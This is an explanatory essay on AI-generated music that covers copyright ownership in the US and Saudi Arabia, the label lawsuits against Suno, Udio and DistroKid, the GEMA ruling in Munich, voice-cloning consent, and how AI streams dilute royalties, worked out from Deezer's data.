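Effort does matter indirectly. When a recording took a week, hardly anyone released one they didn't care about, but people can now generate songs in seconds and release a thousand without listening to any of them. JIPEL warns that artificial acts could saturate streaming services and eclipse human musicians. SZA's objection to pollution from AI data centres also becomes stronger as people generate more songs, even if nobody plays them.

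Jones isn't responsible for what spammers do with the same software. A service can limit uploads or stop recommending junk without banning her. Tidal found that most of its AI-tagged tracks had never been played, which suggests that mass uploads don't reach many listeners directly.

The flood of songs is still a problem for the argument from access. Generators let everyone make a song but don't supply listeners, and each new song makes the others slightly harder to find. Tolulope Balogun, a music production student, was more optimistic. "Now you can't make generic stuff because AI can do it," he told Osho-Williams, predicting that real artists would stand out. Perhaps they will, but most musicians make generic music when they start, so a higher standard would be hardest on beginners.

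### Who owns a generated song in the United States

Effort doesn't determine who owns a song either. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that copyright requires some originality and that hard work alone isn't enough.

Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so anyone may write a ballad about leaving home as long as they don't copy another songwriter's words or melody. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this distinction to generators and concludes that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control" to make the user an author.

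The law firm Finnegan quotes the Office's reasoning that prompts may reflect a user's idea but "do not control the way that idea is expressed." For example, if someone types "slow acoustic ballad about leaving home" twice and gets two different melodies, her words can't have determined either melody.

The Copyright Office does protect what a person adds. Human-written lyrics keep their copyright when a generated voice sings them. If a songwriter uploads a recording of her own tune and the tune is still audible in the result, she keeps her rights to the tune. She can also own a creative arrangement of generated material, or her changes to it. The Office decides case by case, and using AI as an aid doesn't remove protection from human work.

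Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that he said his AI system had made without human involvement. The Copyright Office refused, and two courts agreed that copyright requires a human author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Morgan Lewis (2026) reported, which left the earlier decision standing without giving the Court's own view. Because Thaler claimed no human contribution, the case didn't test the harder question of how much prompting would be enough for copyright. The Office has said that it expects further guidance from the courts, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

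Jason Allen's case is closer to that of someone who prompts songs. Allen won a Colorado art competition in 2022 with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures, so the Copyright Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) replied in its January brief that Allen had selected his favourite of several generated images and then modestly revised it. The Office called the unrevised version a "machine-made image" that was not copyrightable. It added that he could have registered his own edits if he had given up any claim to the generated parts, which he refused to do.

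Allen is right that luck doesn't rule out copyright. But a photographer who catches a bird she never saw still chose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button, and anyone can see those choices in the photograph. Allen needs to show that his prompts determined comparable features of his picture. That will be easier for someone who directed details over many rounds than for someone who kept the best of forty results. As of 7 July 2026, Allen was still asking a federal court to overturn the refusal, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). A ruling in his favour would also help people who prompt songs, since the human authorship requirement applies to music as well.

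### Who owns one in Saudi Arabia

Saudi law also assumes that the author is human. *نظام حماية حقوق المؤلف الجديد ولائحته التنفيذية* (2003), the copyright law in force until August 2026, defines the author as "the person who created the work."

In June 2025 the Saudi Authority for Intellectual Property issued non-binding guidelines on how it applies this idea to AI. According to the law firm Saba IP, a work that AI generates without human intervention gets no protection, while one with enough human input may get it. Human input can include detailed prompts, repeated modifications and edits that express the user's own artistic vision.

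The Saudi position seems more generous than the American one, because the Saudi authority counts detailed prompts as a possible creative contribution. The difference may be small if the authority expects edits as well as prompts. Saba IP advises creators to keep records of their prompts, edits and choices.

Saudi Arabia replaced its copyright law on 12 August 2026. The new law doesn't explicitly cover AI-generated works, but Gowling WLG (2026) expects purely generated material to fall into the public domain. According to Bird & Bird, a 2023 Saudi draft law would have explicitly put such material in the public domain, along with works that had only an insignificant human contribution. Noqta's *Saudi Arabia's New Copyright Law Takes Effect 12 August* (2026) reported that the new law's detailed regulations were still pending on 7 August.

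The new Saudi law treats whoever is named on a work as its author until valid evidence shows otherwise, according to Gowling WLG. If someone puts her name on a generated song, anyone who disputes her authorship therefore has to prove that software made it. The law also gives separate rights to producers of sound recordings. A person who generates a recording might claim to be its producer, though it is unclear whether a Saudi court would agree.

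The table applies both countries' positions to four songs. All the entries are inferences, and a court might disagree with any of them.

| Song | United States | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Jones writes the lyrics and Suno generates the music | Lyrics protected, music probably not | Lyrics protected, music perhaps if she directed it in detail |
| A widower writes a short prompt and keeps one of forty results | Probably not protected | Unclear |
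| A songwriter uploads her own song and a generator adds a band | Her words and melody protected, the added parts probably not | Her words and melody protected, the added parts perhaps |
| Smith makes an AI demo and musicians record it | Recording protected, and the tune as far as he wrote it | Probably the same |

### Earning money from a song nobody owns

A song without copyright can still earn royalties. Spotify pays for plays under its contracts with distributors, so the widower could receive money for his ballad if enough people listened to it. But he would have difficulty stopping other people from using it.

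Suppose the ballad gets two million plays a month, worth $2,000 at the invented rate of a tenth of a cent per play. A stranger downloads it and uploads a copy under another title. Half the plays go to the copy, so the widower earns only $1,000. With an ordinary song, he could demand that the stranger stop and perhaps sue for the lost money. Without copyright, he would have to ask Spotify to treat the copy as spam and hope it agreed about which upload came first.

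The widower would also find it harder to sell the song to anyone else. An advertiser would ordinarily pay to use both a song and its recording, often far more than streaming would earn. If neither has an owner, the advertiser can use them for free. A generator's terms may allow him to sell the song, but his agreement with the software company doesn't bind anyone else.

Jones is in a better position because the vocals on Monet recordings use her lyrics. An advertiser would need permission from her, or from whoever now controls the rights, to use a recording with its vocals, but might be free to use the instrumental. Hallwood's investment is therefore likely to be safest in what Suno didn't make, such as the lyrics, the name and Jones's future work.

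A band that records someone else's song normally owes the songwriter royalties. But if the Velvet Sundown's creators wrote none of the words or melodies themselves, the tribute band probably owes them nothing under American law. The tribute band's own recordings would be protected because humans performed them, so the imitation would have stronger legal protection than the original.

This gives people who generate songs a reason not to disclose it. An advertiser who thinks a human wrote a song will ask for permission and pay, while one who sees that it was made with AI may check whether payment is necessary. Honest uploaders therefore risk losing money by filling in Spotify's voluntary AI Credits.

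## The view that consent and payment should decide what is allowed

Jones writes Xania Monet's lyrics, but Suno trained the voice that sings them on other people's recordings without asking. Some musicians object to that training, not to the software itself, and would accept AI music if the people whose songs and voices it uses had agreed and received a share of the money. The Tasty Biscuits, the Dubai band who were unsettled to learn how companies train the models, seem close to this view. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for artists' copyright, thinks that if AI music is going to exist, it should be "rooted in consent," according to Lahiri's *Better than AI slop and piracy*.

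In October 2024 Newton-Rex published a statement that called unlicensed training an unjust threat to creative people's livelihoods. More than 10,000 people signed it that month, including Thom Yorke of Radiohead and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, an album recorded in empty studios, to protest a British proposal to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. The protesters wanted companies to ask first, whereas under the proposal a songwriter who had never heard of the rule would be treated as having given permission.

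A recorded song usually has two copyright owners. The songwriter, often through a publisher, controls the words and melody, and a record company usually controls the recording. Neither copyright covers the sound of the singer's voice, though other laws may. Whose consent is needed therefore depends on which of these someone wants to use.

| Use | Example | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer copies a ballad so that its model can learn from it | The owners of the song and the recording |
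| Voice | Software sings a new song in a known singer's voice | The singer |
| Cover or remix | A fan asks for a dance version of the ballad | The owner of the song and, for a remix, the owner of the recording |

### Who is suing the generators

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and a rival generator, Udio, in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train AI models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both generators the following month. The companies didn't announce the sums. Udio agreed to build a licensed service that would keep users' songs inside it, and it stopped allowing downloads. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads to paying customers. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether new AI songs used their voices, names or compositions.

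These deals affect other musicians very differently. A song that can't leave Udio can't take plays from anyone on Spotify, but a paying Suno customer can still download a song and send it to a distributor.

Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sony filed a second suit in July. That suit covers thousands more recordings, which Sony had tried and failed to add to the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. On 1 December 2026, the judge in the first case gave Udio until 18 December to hand over a sample of its users' prompts and the tracks it made from them. A neutral statistician is helping the two sides choose a representative sample, which could show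 whether users often get tracks close to Sony recordings or whether Sony's lawyers had to work hard to get their examples.

Schwarzkopp (2026) reported in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that Suno launched its v6 model on 9 September 2026 and presented it as the product of a partnership with the music industry. The partners were Warner, BMG and Believe, according to Le Fil IA's *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news story.

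Nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony sued Suno again, arguing that it had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). Such a claim complicates the idea of a licensed generator. A developer could, for instance, train a new model partly on songs generated by an old one, and the musicians whose work trained the old model would then have contributed to the new one without agreeing to either.

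The second suit lists 60,202 recordings, compared with 560 in the first. The judge had told the labels to bring the extra recordings in a parallel case, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a news item from PayAuthors, which tracks copyright cases. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. Suno could owe up to $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second, where even the minimum would be $45 million. Suno therefore has a strong reason to settle unless it is confident of its defence.

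### Suno's defence

In its answer to the second suit, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP. It says this was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

Fair use is an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process the public never sees and that the result was a new product. It also accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

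The defence has some force, since copyright doesn't protect ideas. A generator that learns only to put a quiet verse before a loud chorus has taken nothing that belongs to a songwriter. People learn to write songs from other people's records too. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) quotes Tobias Holzmüller, who runs the German collecting society GEMA, calling that comparison "completely ridiculous" because a machine can process millions of sound files in split seconds. Speed doesn't seem decisive by itself, since a person who had heard every record ever made would still be free to write songs. The larger difference is that a trained generator can compete with all songwriters at once, while a well-trained songwriter may compete with only a few.

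The labels' argument about "market dilution" relies on that difference. Copyright owners normally complain about copies that replace the original, but the labels also complain about new songs that copy none of theirs and still take listeners away. American judges have disagreed about this argument in cases over books. In 2025 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* thought it could often defeat a fair use defence, while the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* compared the new competition to competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well.

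Suno could also win on fair use but still lose on how it got the recordings. The labels say Suno broke through YouTube's "rolling cipher," which is meant to stop downloads, and American law treats breaking such protections as a separate offence from copying. Suno disputes whether the cipher is the kind of protection the law covers. It has asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge decides on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The motions that could settle the first case are not due until June 2027, so musicians will probably wait a long time for an answer.

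### What the labels want from DistroKid

To prove market dilution, the labels need to know how many generated songs reach streaming services and how much those songs earn. Suno can't tell them, because it doesn't track songs after users export them. In October 2026 Universal and Sony therefore asked a federal court in Manhattan to order DistroKid to hand over its data.

*UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) describes a motion for evidence, although its headline calls this a lawsuit. *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen* (Nehrkorn, 2026) also describes an attempt to force the distributor to disclose data. DistroKid says it is a third party in the Suno litigation and will continue to cooperate with the legal process.

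The labels want monthly totals of the tracks DistroKid's detection software analysed, the number it flagged as AI-generated and the royalties those tracks earned. DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one streaming service in six months, or about 66,000 a day, which was more than half of everything the service received. Its records would be much better evidence than the public data. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) describes one public sample, 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to a set of charts in early 2026, of which Suno had made 90.4 percent and DistroKid had distributed 75.8 percent. But people who enter AI songs in a chart want the songs to be noticed, so the sample probably contains few spammers.

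Universal is also suing DistroKid directly, in a case filed in Delaware on 15 September. It says DistroKid kept distributing sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings, even after acknowledging that it had no right to some of them. Making such a version takes a few seconds and doesn't require AI. Universal also alleges that DistroKid presents itself as an ally against "slop" while flooding services with it. Universal stresses that the suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music.

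On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It says Universal has pointed to only five instances in which it kept distributing tracks that streaming services hadn't flagged, out of tens of millions of recordings. It also says it charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing from extra uploads. That is true, but it still collects the fee from spammers. Universal argues that DistroKid tolerates such uploads because a bigger catalogue raises its market value (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*).

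DistroKid's other argument is weaker. According to Boles, the company says that Universal has more to gain from fake plays than any distributor because it holds about 35 percent of the recorded music market. But under the royalty formula, Universal gains only if bots play its own songs, and fake plays of anyone else's tracks reduce its share.

The dispute may also hurt musicians who have done nothing wrong. Houghton reports that DistroKid's recent clean-up has sometimes removed legitimate human artists, who then had to wait for slow customer support.

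### The ruling in Munich

GEMA collects fees for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. It sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs. GEMA had prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, without describing the melody, and Suno had produced songs very similar to "Forever Young," "Daddy Cool" and other hits.

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to the law firm Reed Smith in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the court found that Suno's model had memorised the songs, so keeping the model on German servers was itself a form of copying. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court compared the model to an MP3, which discards some of the sound but still contains the song. Suno had argued that its model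 contained only learned patterns. It also blamed the output's resemblance to the songs on GEMA's prompts, some of which GEMA had entered more than 100 times. The judges considered the prompts too simple to explain the resemblance.

The court was probably right about these six songs. Someone who had never heard "Daddy Cool" could set its words to many different tunes, so even one close match in a hundred attempts would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But training data is likely to include many copies of famous songs, including live versions and covers, which makes them easier to memorise. The same test might find nothing for an album track by a little-known singer, even if Suno had used her recording in the same way.

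The judges also applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected the fair use defense, because simple prompts had produced songs very similar to the originals. American courts don't have to follow that ruling. A record company couldn't easily repeat GEMA's success, because the court's power to judge what happened in America came from a German law that covers only collecting societies.

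Suno said after the ruling that it might appeal, and other German judges may disagree with the decision. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg held that creating a training dataset could fall under European exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. One of these exceptions lets owners opt out, but the court indicated that an opt-out might not count if software can't read it, so a songwriter who writes "no AI training" on her website might not have opted out.

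The Munich decision gives only limited help to supporters of consent, because it relies heavily on the model reproducing songs. A developer that prevented memorisation would have a better defence, even if it still used everyone's music without asking. GEMA, however, reads the ruling broadly. In its *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Holzmüller says that AI companies "must pay for licences."

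A week before the ruling, GEMA launched PLAI as an alternative, a dataset of about 178,000 sound files with the rights needed for training, and it had already signed one customer. This shows that licensed training is possible, but PLAI is small compared with the millions of recordings Suno used.

The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What it concerns | Status |
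|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, first suit | 560 recordings | Motions that could decide it due on 22 June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, second suit | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause on 30 October |
| Sony against Udio, first suit | Training on Sony's recordings | Sample of Udio's logs due on 18 December |
| Sony against Udio, second suit | Thousands more recordings | Continuing |
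| GEMA against Suno | Six songs | GEMA won in July, and Suno said it might appeal |
| Universal against DistroKid | 1,000 recordings | Universal's reply to the motion to dismiss due on 15 January 2027 |

### Talal Maddah at his daughter's wedding

Consent is simplest when a living singer controls her own voice. In 2023 Grimes invited people to use her voice in AI songs and offered to split the royalties equally on any that succeeded. Spotify already removes unauthorized voice clones when the singer complains. It is harder to decide what a generator's maker owes a singer when the generator doesn't imitate anyone in particular, because one trained on hundreds of country singers may produce a voice that sounds a little like each of them. The country musician Jason Isbell and several others have filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting musicians' identifying attributes, according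 to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

Singers who have died can't make an offer like Grimes's. Talal Maddah, one of Saudi Arabia's best-loved singers, died in 2000. His daughter Nagham planned to walk into her wedding to instrumental music, but Nasser Al-Ojan, a music designer, suggested that her father should "somehow be present." He isolated Maddah's voice from 59 songs that covered the singer's whole range, so that the software could imitate how the voice moved between low and high notes. The process took 48 hours and produced a version of one of Maddah's songs with Nagham's name in it, as Arab News reported in February 2025.

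This does not seem to have harmed anyone. The guests knew that Maddah was dead, the song was one he had chosen to sing, and his daughter wanted it. Yet it involved all three uses that need consent: Al-Ojan used 59 recordings, a recognisable voice and an existing song whose words he changed. Nagham could speak for the family, but other people may own the recordings and the song.

Maddah died in 2000 and is unlikely to have left instructions about voice cloning, so his family would have to guess his wishes from what he did in life. A father who sang for a living might well have been glad to sing at his daughter's wedding. It would be much harder to guess whether he would have wanted to release a new album in 2026.

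Another approach is to let the heirs decide. California, for example, now generally requires an estate's permission for commercial digital replicas of performers who died within the past 70 years. This at least gives a company someone to ask. But heirs may disagree with each other, and they receive the money while the risk is to the singer's reputation. If a family agreed to a jingle because a soft-drink company offered enough money, that would be little evidence that the singer would have agreed.

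Atheer Al-Amoudi told Arab News that copying an artist requires "a form of consent or at least a disclaimer." A disclaimer like Amr Mostafa's keeps a clone from fooling listeners, but it doesn't give the singer any say. Al-Amoudi also said that hearing a dead singer's voice makes one wonder how the singer would feel and "if they would sing it the same way." A sensible compromise might let heirs approve uses close to what the singer did in life and require some evidence of the singer's own wishes for anything else. That rule would easily allow Maddah's wedding song but probably not the jingle.

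### Spotify's cover and remix tool

In May 2026 Spotify and Universal announced licences for a generative AI tool that will let fans make covers and remixes. Only songs by "participating artists and songwriters" will be available. The tool will be a paid addition to a Premium subscription, and Spotify says artists and songwriters will earn money from it on top of what they already receive.

By late August Spotify had also signed an agreement with Kobalt, a large independent music publisher. Spotify still described the tool as "upcoming," and its announcements with Universal and Kobalt gave no price or launch date.

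Spotify needs permission from publishers as well as record companies because a cover uses the song, while a remix usually uses the recording too. A pop song may have several writers with different publishers. If a Kobalt songwriter wants to take part but her co-writer at another publisher doesn't, her consent alone may not be enough.

Songwriters would have more control over these AI covers than American law gives them over covers by human singers. Once a song is out, anyone in the United States may record and release an audio cover without the songwriter's permission by paying them a fixed fee, as long as the cover doesn't change the basic melody or the song's fundamental character. A supporter of consent needs to explain why software should be treated differently. One reason is that a human singer has to learn and record each cover, whereas fans with a generator could make thousands in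 an afternoon. Another is that a fan may want changes the fixed-fee rule doesn't allow, such as turning a lament into a dance track.

Spotify says participants will "directly share in the value" that the tool generates, but it hasn't announced how it will divide the money, and the method could make a big difference. Suppose the add-on costs $5 a month and $3.50 of that goes to rights holders. If a fan remixes ten songs in a month and Spotify divides her $3.50 equally among them, each song gets 35 cents. That is as much as 350 ordinary plays would earn at a hypothetical rate of a tenth of a cent per play, though the artist would have to share it with the label, the publisher and the songwriters. If Spotify instead pooled all the money and divided it by how often people played the remixes, most of it might go to a few famous songs.

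### Whether musicians could refuse

Newton-Rex is mainly concerned about whether fans will be able to share what they make with the tool. If they can, he expects remixes to "flood Spotify and drown out other songs," which would pressure more musicians to sign up. When Lahiri reported his comments, Spotify hadn't said whether remixes would be private or shareable.

A singer who doesn't want strangers to rework her songs can turn down the remix money, but she would still have to compete with remixes of her rivals' songs if they take part. If fans share 5,000 versions of those rivals' hits, any of them could appear in a playlist where one of her songs might have been. After a year of falling plays, she may sign up even though she still doesn't want her songs remixed.

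Spotify says that every creation "drives listeners back to the original song." If that is true, musicians have a good reason to join. But it also strengthens Newton-Rex's point, because participants would gain attention as well as money, and musicians who refused would fall further behind.

Alex Norström, Spotify's co-chief executive, gives a better reply when he says the tool is preferable to slop and piracy. Fans already speed up and slow down songs without permission, as Universal complains in its suit against DistroKid. A licensed tool would pay musicians for what fans are doing anyway. Still, this is a stronger argument for letting fans make remixes than for letting them publish those remixes beside ordinary songs.

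Competitive pressure doesn't always make consent worthless. Many musicians felt they had little choice about joining Spotify, and few people would say this means Spotify has no right to play their songs. But Spotify could reduce the pressure quite easily by keeping remixes private, or by leaving shared ones out of recommendations and paying for them only from what users spend on the tool. Musicians who stayed out would then lose much less.

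### When a record company agrees for its artists

A record company that owns a recording can often license it without asking the singer again, and a session guitarist paid by the day may have even less say. Universal and Warner settled with Udio as owners, and they have reasons to do so that their artists may not share. For example, a company with millions of recordings can earn a useful sum from very small payments for each one.

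Suppose an AI music company pays $50 million a year to license 10 million recordings and divides the money equally, so each recording earns $5. A label with a million recordings receives $5 million, while a singer's 12 songs earn $60 before her label takes its share. She might reasonably prefer to keep her songs out of the deal, but her label has little reason to agree.

In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union that stopped its members from recording in 1942, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The suit shows that musicians may still sue a label that licenses music in the name of protecting them.

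Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, calls the agreement with Spotify "firmly artist-centric." In a memo in October 2025, he also told staff that Universal would not license any model that used an artist's voice, or made new songs from an artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. That promise is substantial, but it doesn't mention training, in which a company may use a recording without anyone recognising it in the result. The musicians behind the silent album were protesting against this use.

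Collecting societies offer another way to pay people. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, told DW that they are more inclusive than record companies, because a composer doesn't need to be famous to join one. GEMA could therefore get money to songwriters who would never negotiate with Suno themselves. But it would license many members' songs together, which may make it hard for a composer to refuse if they don't want their work used in AI at any price. Requiring individual consent makes refusal easier, but AI companies may then pay mainly the people they choose to approach.

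### Competition from licensed music

Licensing doesn't stop generated songs from competing with human ones. Suppose one film composer agrees to let a generator train on her work and another refuses. If a producer then uses the generator for a scene the second composer would have scored, that composer loses the job even though the generator wasn't trained on his music.

By the standard of consent and payment, nobody has wronged him. He would have no complaint if the first composer had written the music for the scene herself for less money, and musicians have never needed their rivals' permission to work. He might answer that one rival can score only so many films. But that objection is to the quantity of music that software can produce, and it would apply however fairly the developer treated the musicians whose work it used. Supporters of consent can either accept his loss or look for a rule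 that goes beyond consent.

Holzmüller wants such a rule. He told DW that GEMA doesn't want to "clear Suno from the face of the earth," but that the only way to stop AI music from pushing out human music is to "put a price tag on the output." He believes people would keep choosing human music if licences made generated music as expensive. He said Suno's users generate about 7 million songs a day, and about 75,000 of them reach streaming services. A charge on streaming alone would therefore miss almost 99 percent of the songs, including any that people use in videos or films.

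Besides paying songwriters for the use of their work, a price set that high would work like a tariff, protecting musicians from a cheaper competitor at the expense of people who can't afford a composer. It would also need to apply to every important generator, since a film producer could otherwise switch to one whose developer paid nothing. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, has asked European lawmakers to help prevent AI companies from moving to countries that don't respect copyright.

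## Whether AI tracks take income from human musicians

Holzmüller wants a price on generated music to protect songwriters from cheap competition, so his case depends partly on how much income they are losing to it. Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder signed a 2024 open letter warning that AI could "substantially dilute the royalty pools" and that this would be catastrophic for many working musicians. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 69 percent of 9,000 people in eight countries thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods.

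Spotify has described a much smaller problem. In September 2025, Duboff said that tracks that appeared to be generated mainly from prompts had a "de minimis level of engagement," or too little to matter. He said that music that takes little effort to make tends to be low quality and "doesn't tend to find an audience," as Music Business Worldwide reported.

Duboff didn't say what percentage of plays go to AI tracks. The October 2026 update apparently didn't either, since the accounts by Houghton and EconoTimes give counts of tracks but no share of plays. Spotify's claim that AI tracks miss the 1,000-play threshold ten times as often as other tracks fits what Duboff said, but it doesn't show how many plays go to the AI tracks that reach the threshold.

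On the day Duboff called engagement negligible, Spotify also warned that spam could dilute the royalty pool if "left unchecked." Both statements can be true if engagement is low partly because Spotify keeps deleting spam. In that case, the low figure shows that the deletions work but is little help in predicting what would happen without them.

AI can reduce musicians' income in several ways. Someone can use bots to stream generated tracks and collect money from the royalty pool, listeners can play generated songs instead of human musicians' work, and video producers can use a generator instead of hiring a composer. Streaming data cover bot streams fairly well, listeners' choices less well, and lost composing work not at all.

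### What a share of streams costs

The royalty formula divides the pool by share of streams, so every AI stream that a service pays for lowers the value of all the others.

In a hypothetical month, the royalty pool holds $1 million and human musicians get 250 million streams. Each stream is worth 0.4 cents, so a band with 500,000 streams earns $2,000. If AI tracks add about 1.26 million streams, they make up 0.5 percent of the new total. Their owners collect the same share of the pool, $5,000, and the band's payment falls to $1,990.

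If the service identifies 70 percent of those AI streams as artificial and excludes them, about 377,000 remain. They earn roughly $1,500, and the band loses $3.

Both percentages are Deezer's figures from 2025, and its latest figures are higher. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that fully AI-generated music made up 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer in October 2026, and that up to 85 percent of the streams of such music in 2025 were fraudulent. The table repeats the calculation with these numbers.

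| AI share of all streams | Share of AI streams excluded | Lost from a $1 million pool | Lost by a band earning $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (2025) | None | $5,000 | $10 |
| 0.5% (2025) | 70% | About $1,500 | $3 |
| 1% (2026, low) | 85% | About $1,500 | $3 |
| 3% (2026, high) | 85% | About $4,600 | $9 |
| 3% (2026, high) | None | $30,000 | $60 |

By the low estimate, the cost to musicians hasn't changed since 2025, because all the growth in AI streams was in plays that Deezer doesn't pay for. By the high estimate, it has tripled. The cost could be higher still, because "up to 85 percent" is a maximum. If Deezer caught only half of the AI streams in a month when they made up 3 percent of the total, the pool would lose about $15,000.

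Real services don't follow the formula exactly. Spotify pays nothing for tracks below its threshold, and since 2023 Deezer has given extra weight to artists with a regular audience. Both rules move money away from tracks that hardly anyone plays, so the losses in the table are probably a little too high.

Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024. If AI tracks had earned the same share of that as in the two 2026 rows with exclusions, they would have collected between $15 million and $46 million. A musician who calls that a drain and an executive who calls it de minimis could be describing the same amount. The people who uploaded the tracks may have made a good living even though the band lost less than half a percent of its income.

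### Deezer's count of uploads and streams

Since the beginning of 2025, Deezer has run its AI-detection software on the music it receives and published the results every few months. It also looks for manipulated streams, whether or not AI made the music.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | AI streams judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – | – |
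| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | – | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | About 85% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% in 2025 |

The April 2025 share comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Most of the other early figures come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). The magazine reported the January 2026 figures in *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and the April 2026 figures in *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*.

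In July 2026 Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told RTL that 90,000 AI-generated songs were arriving each day (*90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026). The next day Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. Deezer's October wording is more cautious. It puts the share above half on peak days, so the share is presumably below half on many others.

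The table also gives a rough estimate of how many other tracks people upload. In April 2025, 20,000 AI tracks a day made up 18 percent of the total, which leaves about 91,000 others. The same calculation gives about 97,000 a day in November, 94,000 in January 2026 and 95,000 in April. AI tracks have therefore added to a steady supply of other music. Human musicians don't seem to have stopped releasing songs because of them, at least on Deezer, though some of the 95,000 may be AI tracks that the software missed.

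Deezer says it detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, but the daily figures add up to fewer than 30 million. The most likely explanation is that Deezer also scanned music it already had or rechecked tracks it had missed, so the 42 million shouldn't be treated as new uploads from those 20 months.

### Why so many uploads get so few streams

AI could supply half of all new music and still be a tiny part of what people play. One person can upload a track in a few seconds, but it is streamed only when a listener or a bot plays it. New tracks also compete with all older recordings. A subscriber who spends the evening listening to Fleetwood Mac adds dozens of streams to the total and none to that day's uploads. Consistent with this, Tidal found that the vast majority of its AI-tagged tracks had never been played.

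Belfiore reported that Deezer planned to delete tracks that nobody had listened to for several months, along with tracks linked to fraud. Unplayed tracks take nothing from the royalty pool, so deleting them won't return any money to musicians. AI tracks' share of uploads, the figure headlines tend to use, is therefore a poor guide to lost income.

Most fraud on Deezer doesn't involve fully AI-generated music. In 2025 the company judged 8 percent of all streams to be fraudulent, according to Music In Africa. If AI tracks had between 1 and 3 percent of streams and 85 percent of those were fraudulent, fake plays of AI tracks made up between 0.85 and 2.55 percent of all streams, or roughly a tenth to a third of the fraud. The rest involved tracks that Deezer hadn't identified as AI, perhaps including songs by real musicians who bought plays. Companies that sell bot plays present them as a valid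 way for musicians to grow their brand, according to WIPO's article.

If Deezer paid for all those fake plays, they would take 8 percent of the pool, or $80,000 of the hypothetical $1 million. Musicians worried about royalties have more to gain from good fraud detection than from a ban on AI songs.

### Why Spotify's figures may differ

SoundGuys noted in *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (April 2026) that only Deezer was tagging AI music and publishing the numbers. Tidal has since published the AI share of its own uploads, which was at first similar to Deezer's and later higher. So Deezer isn't the only service receiving large numbers of AI tracks, and Spotify probably receives a comparable number, since distributors usually send a track to all the services at once.

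Deezer's figure for AI's share of streams is much harder to apply to Spotify. Spotify still recommends some generated songs, while Deezer recommends none that it detects, so AI's share of genuine listening would be higher on Spotify.

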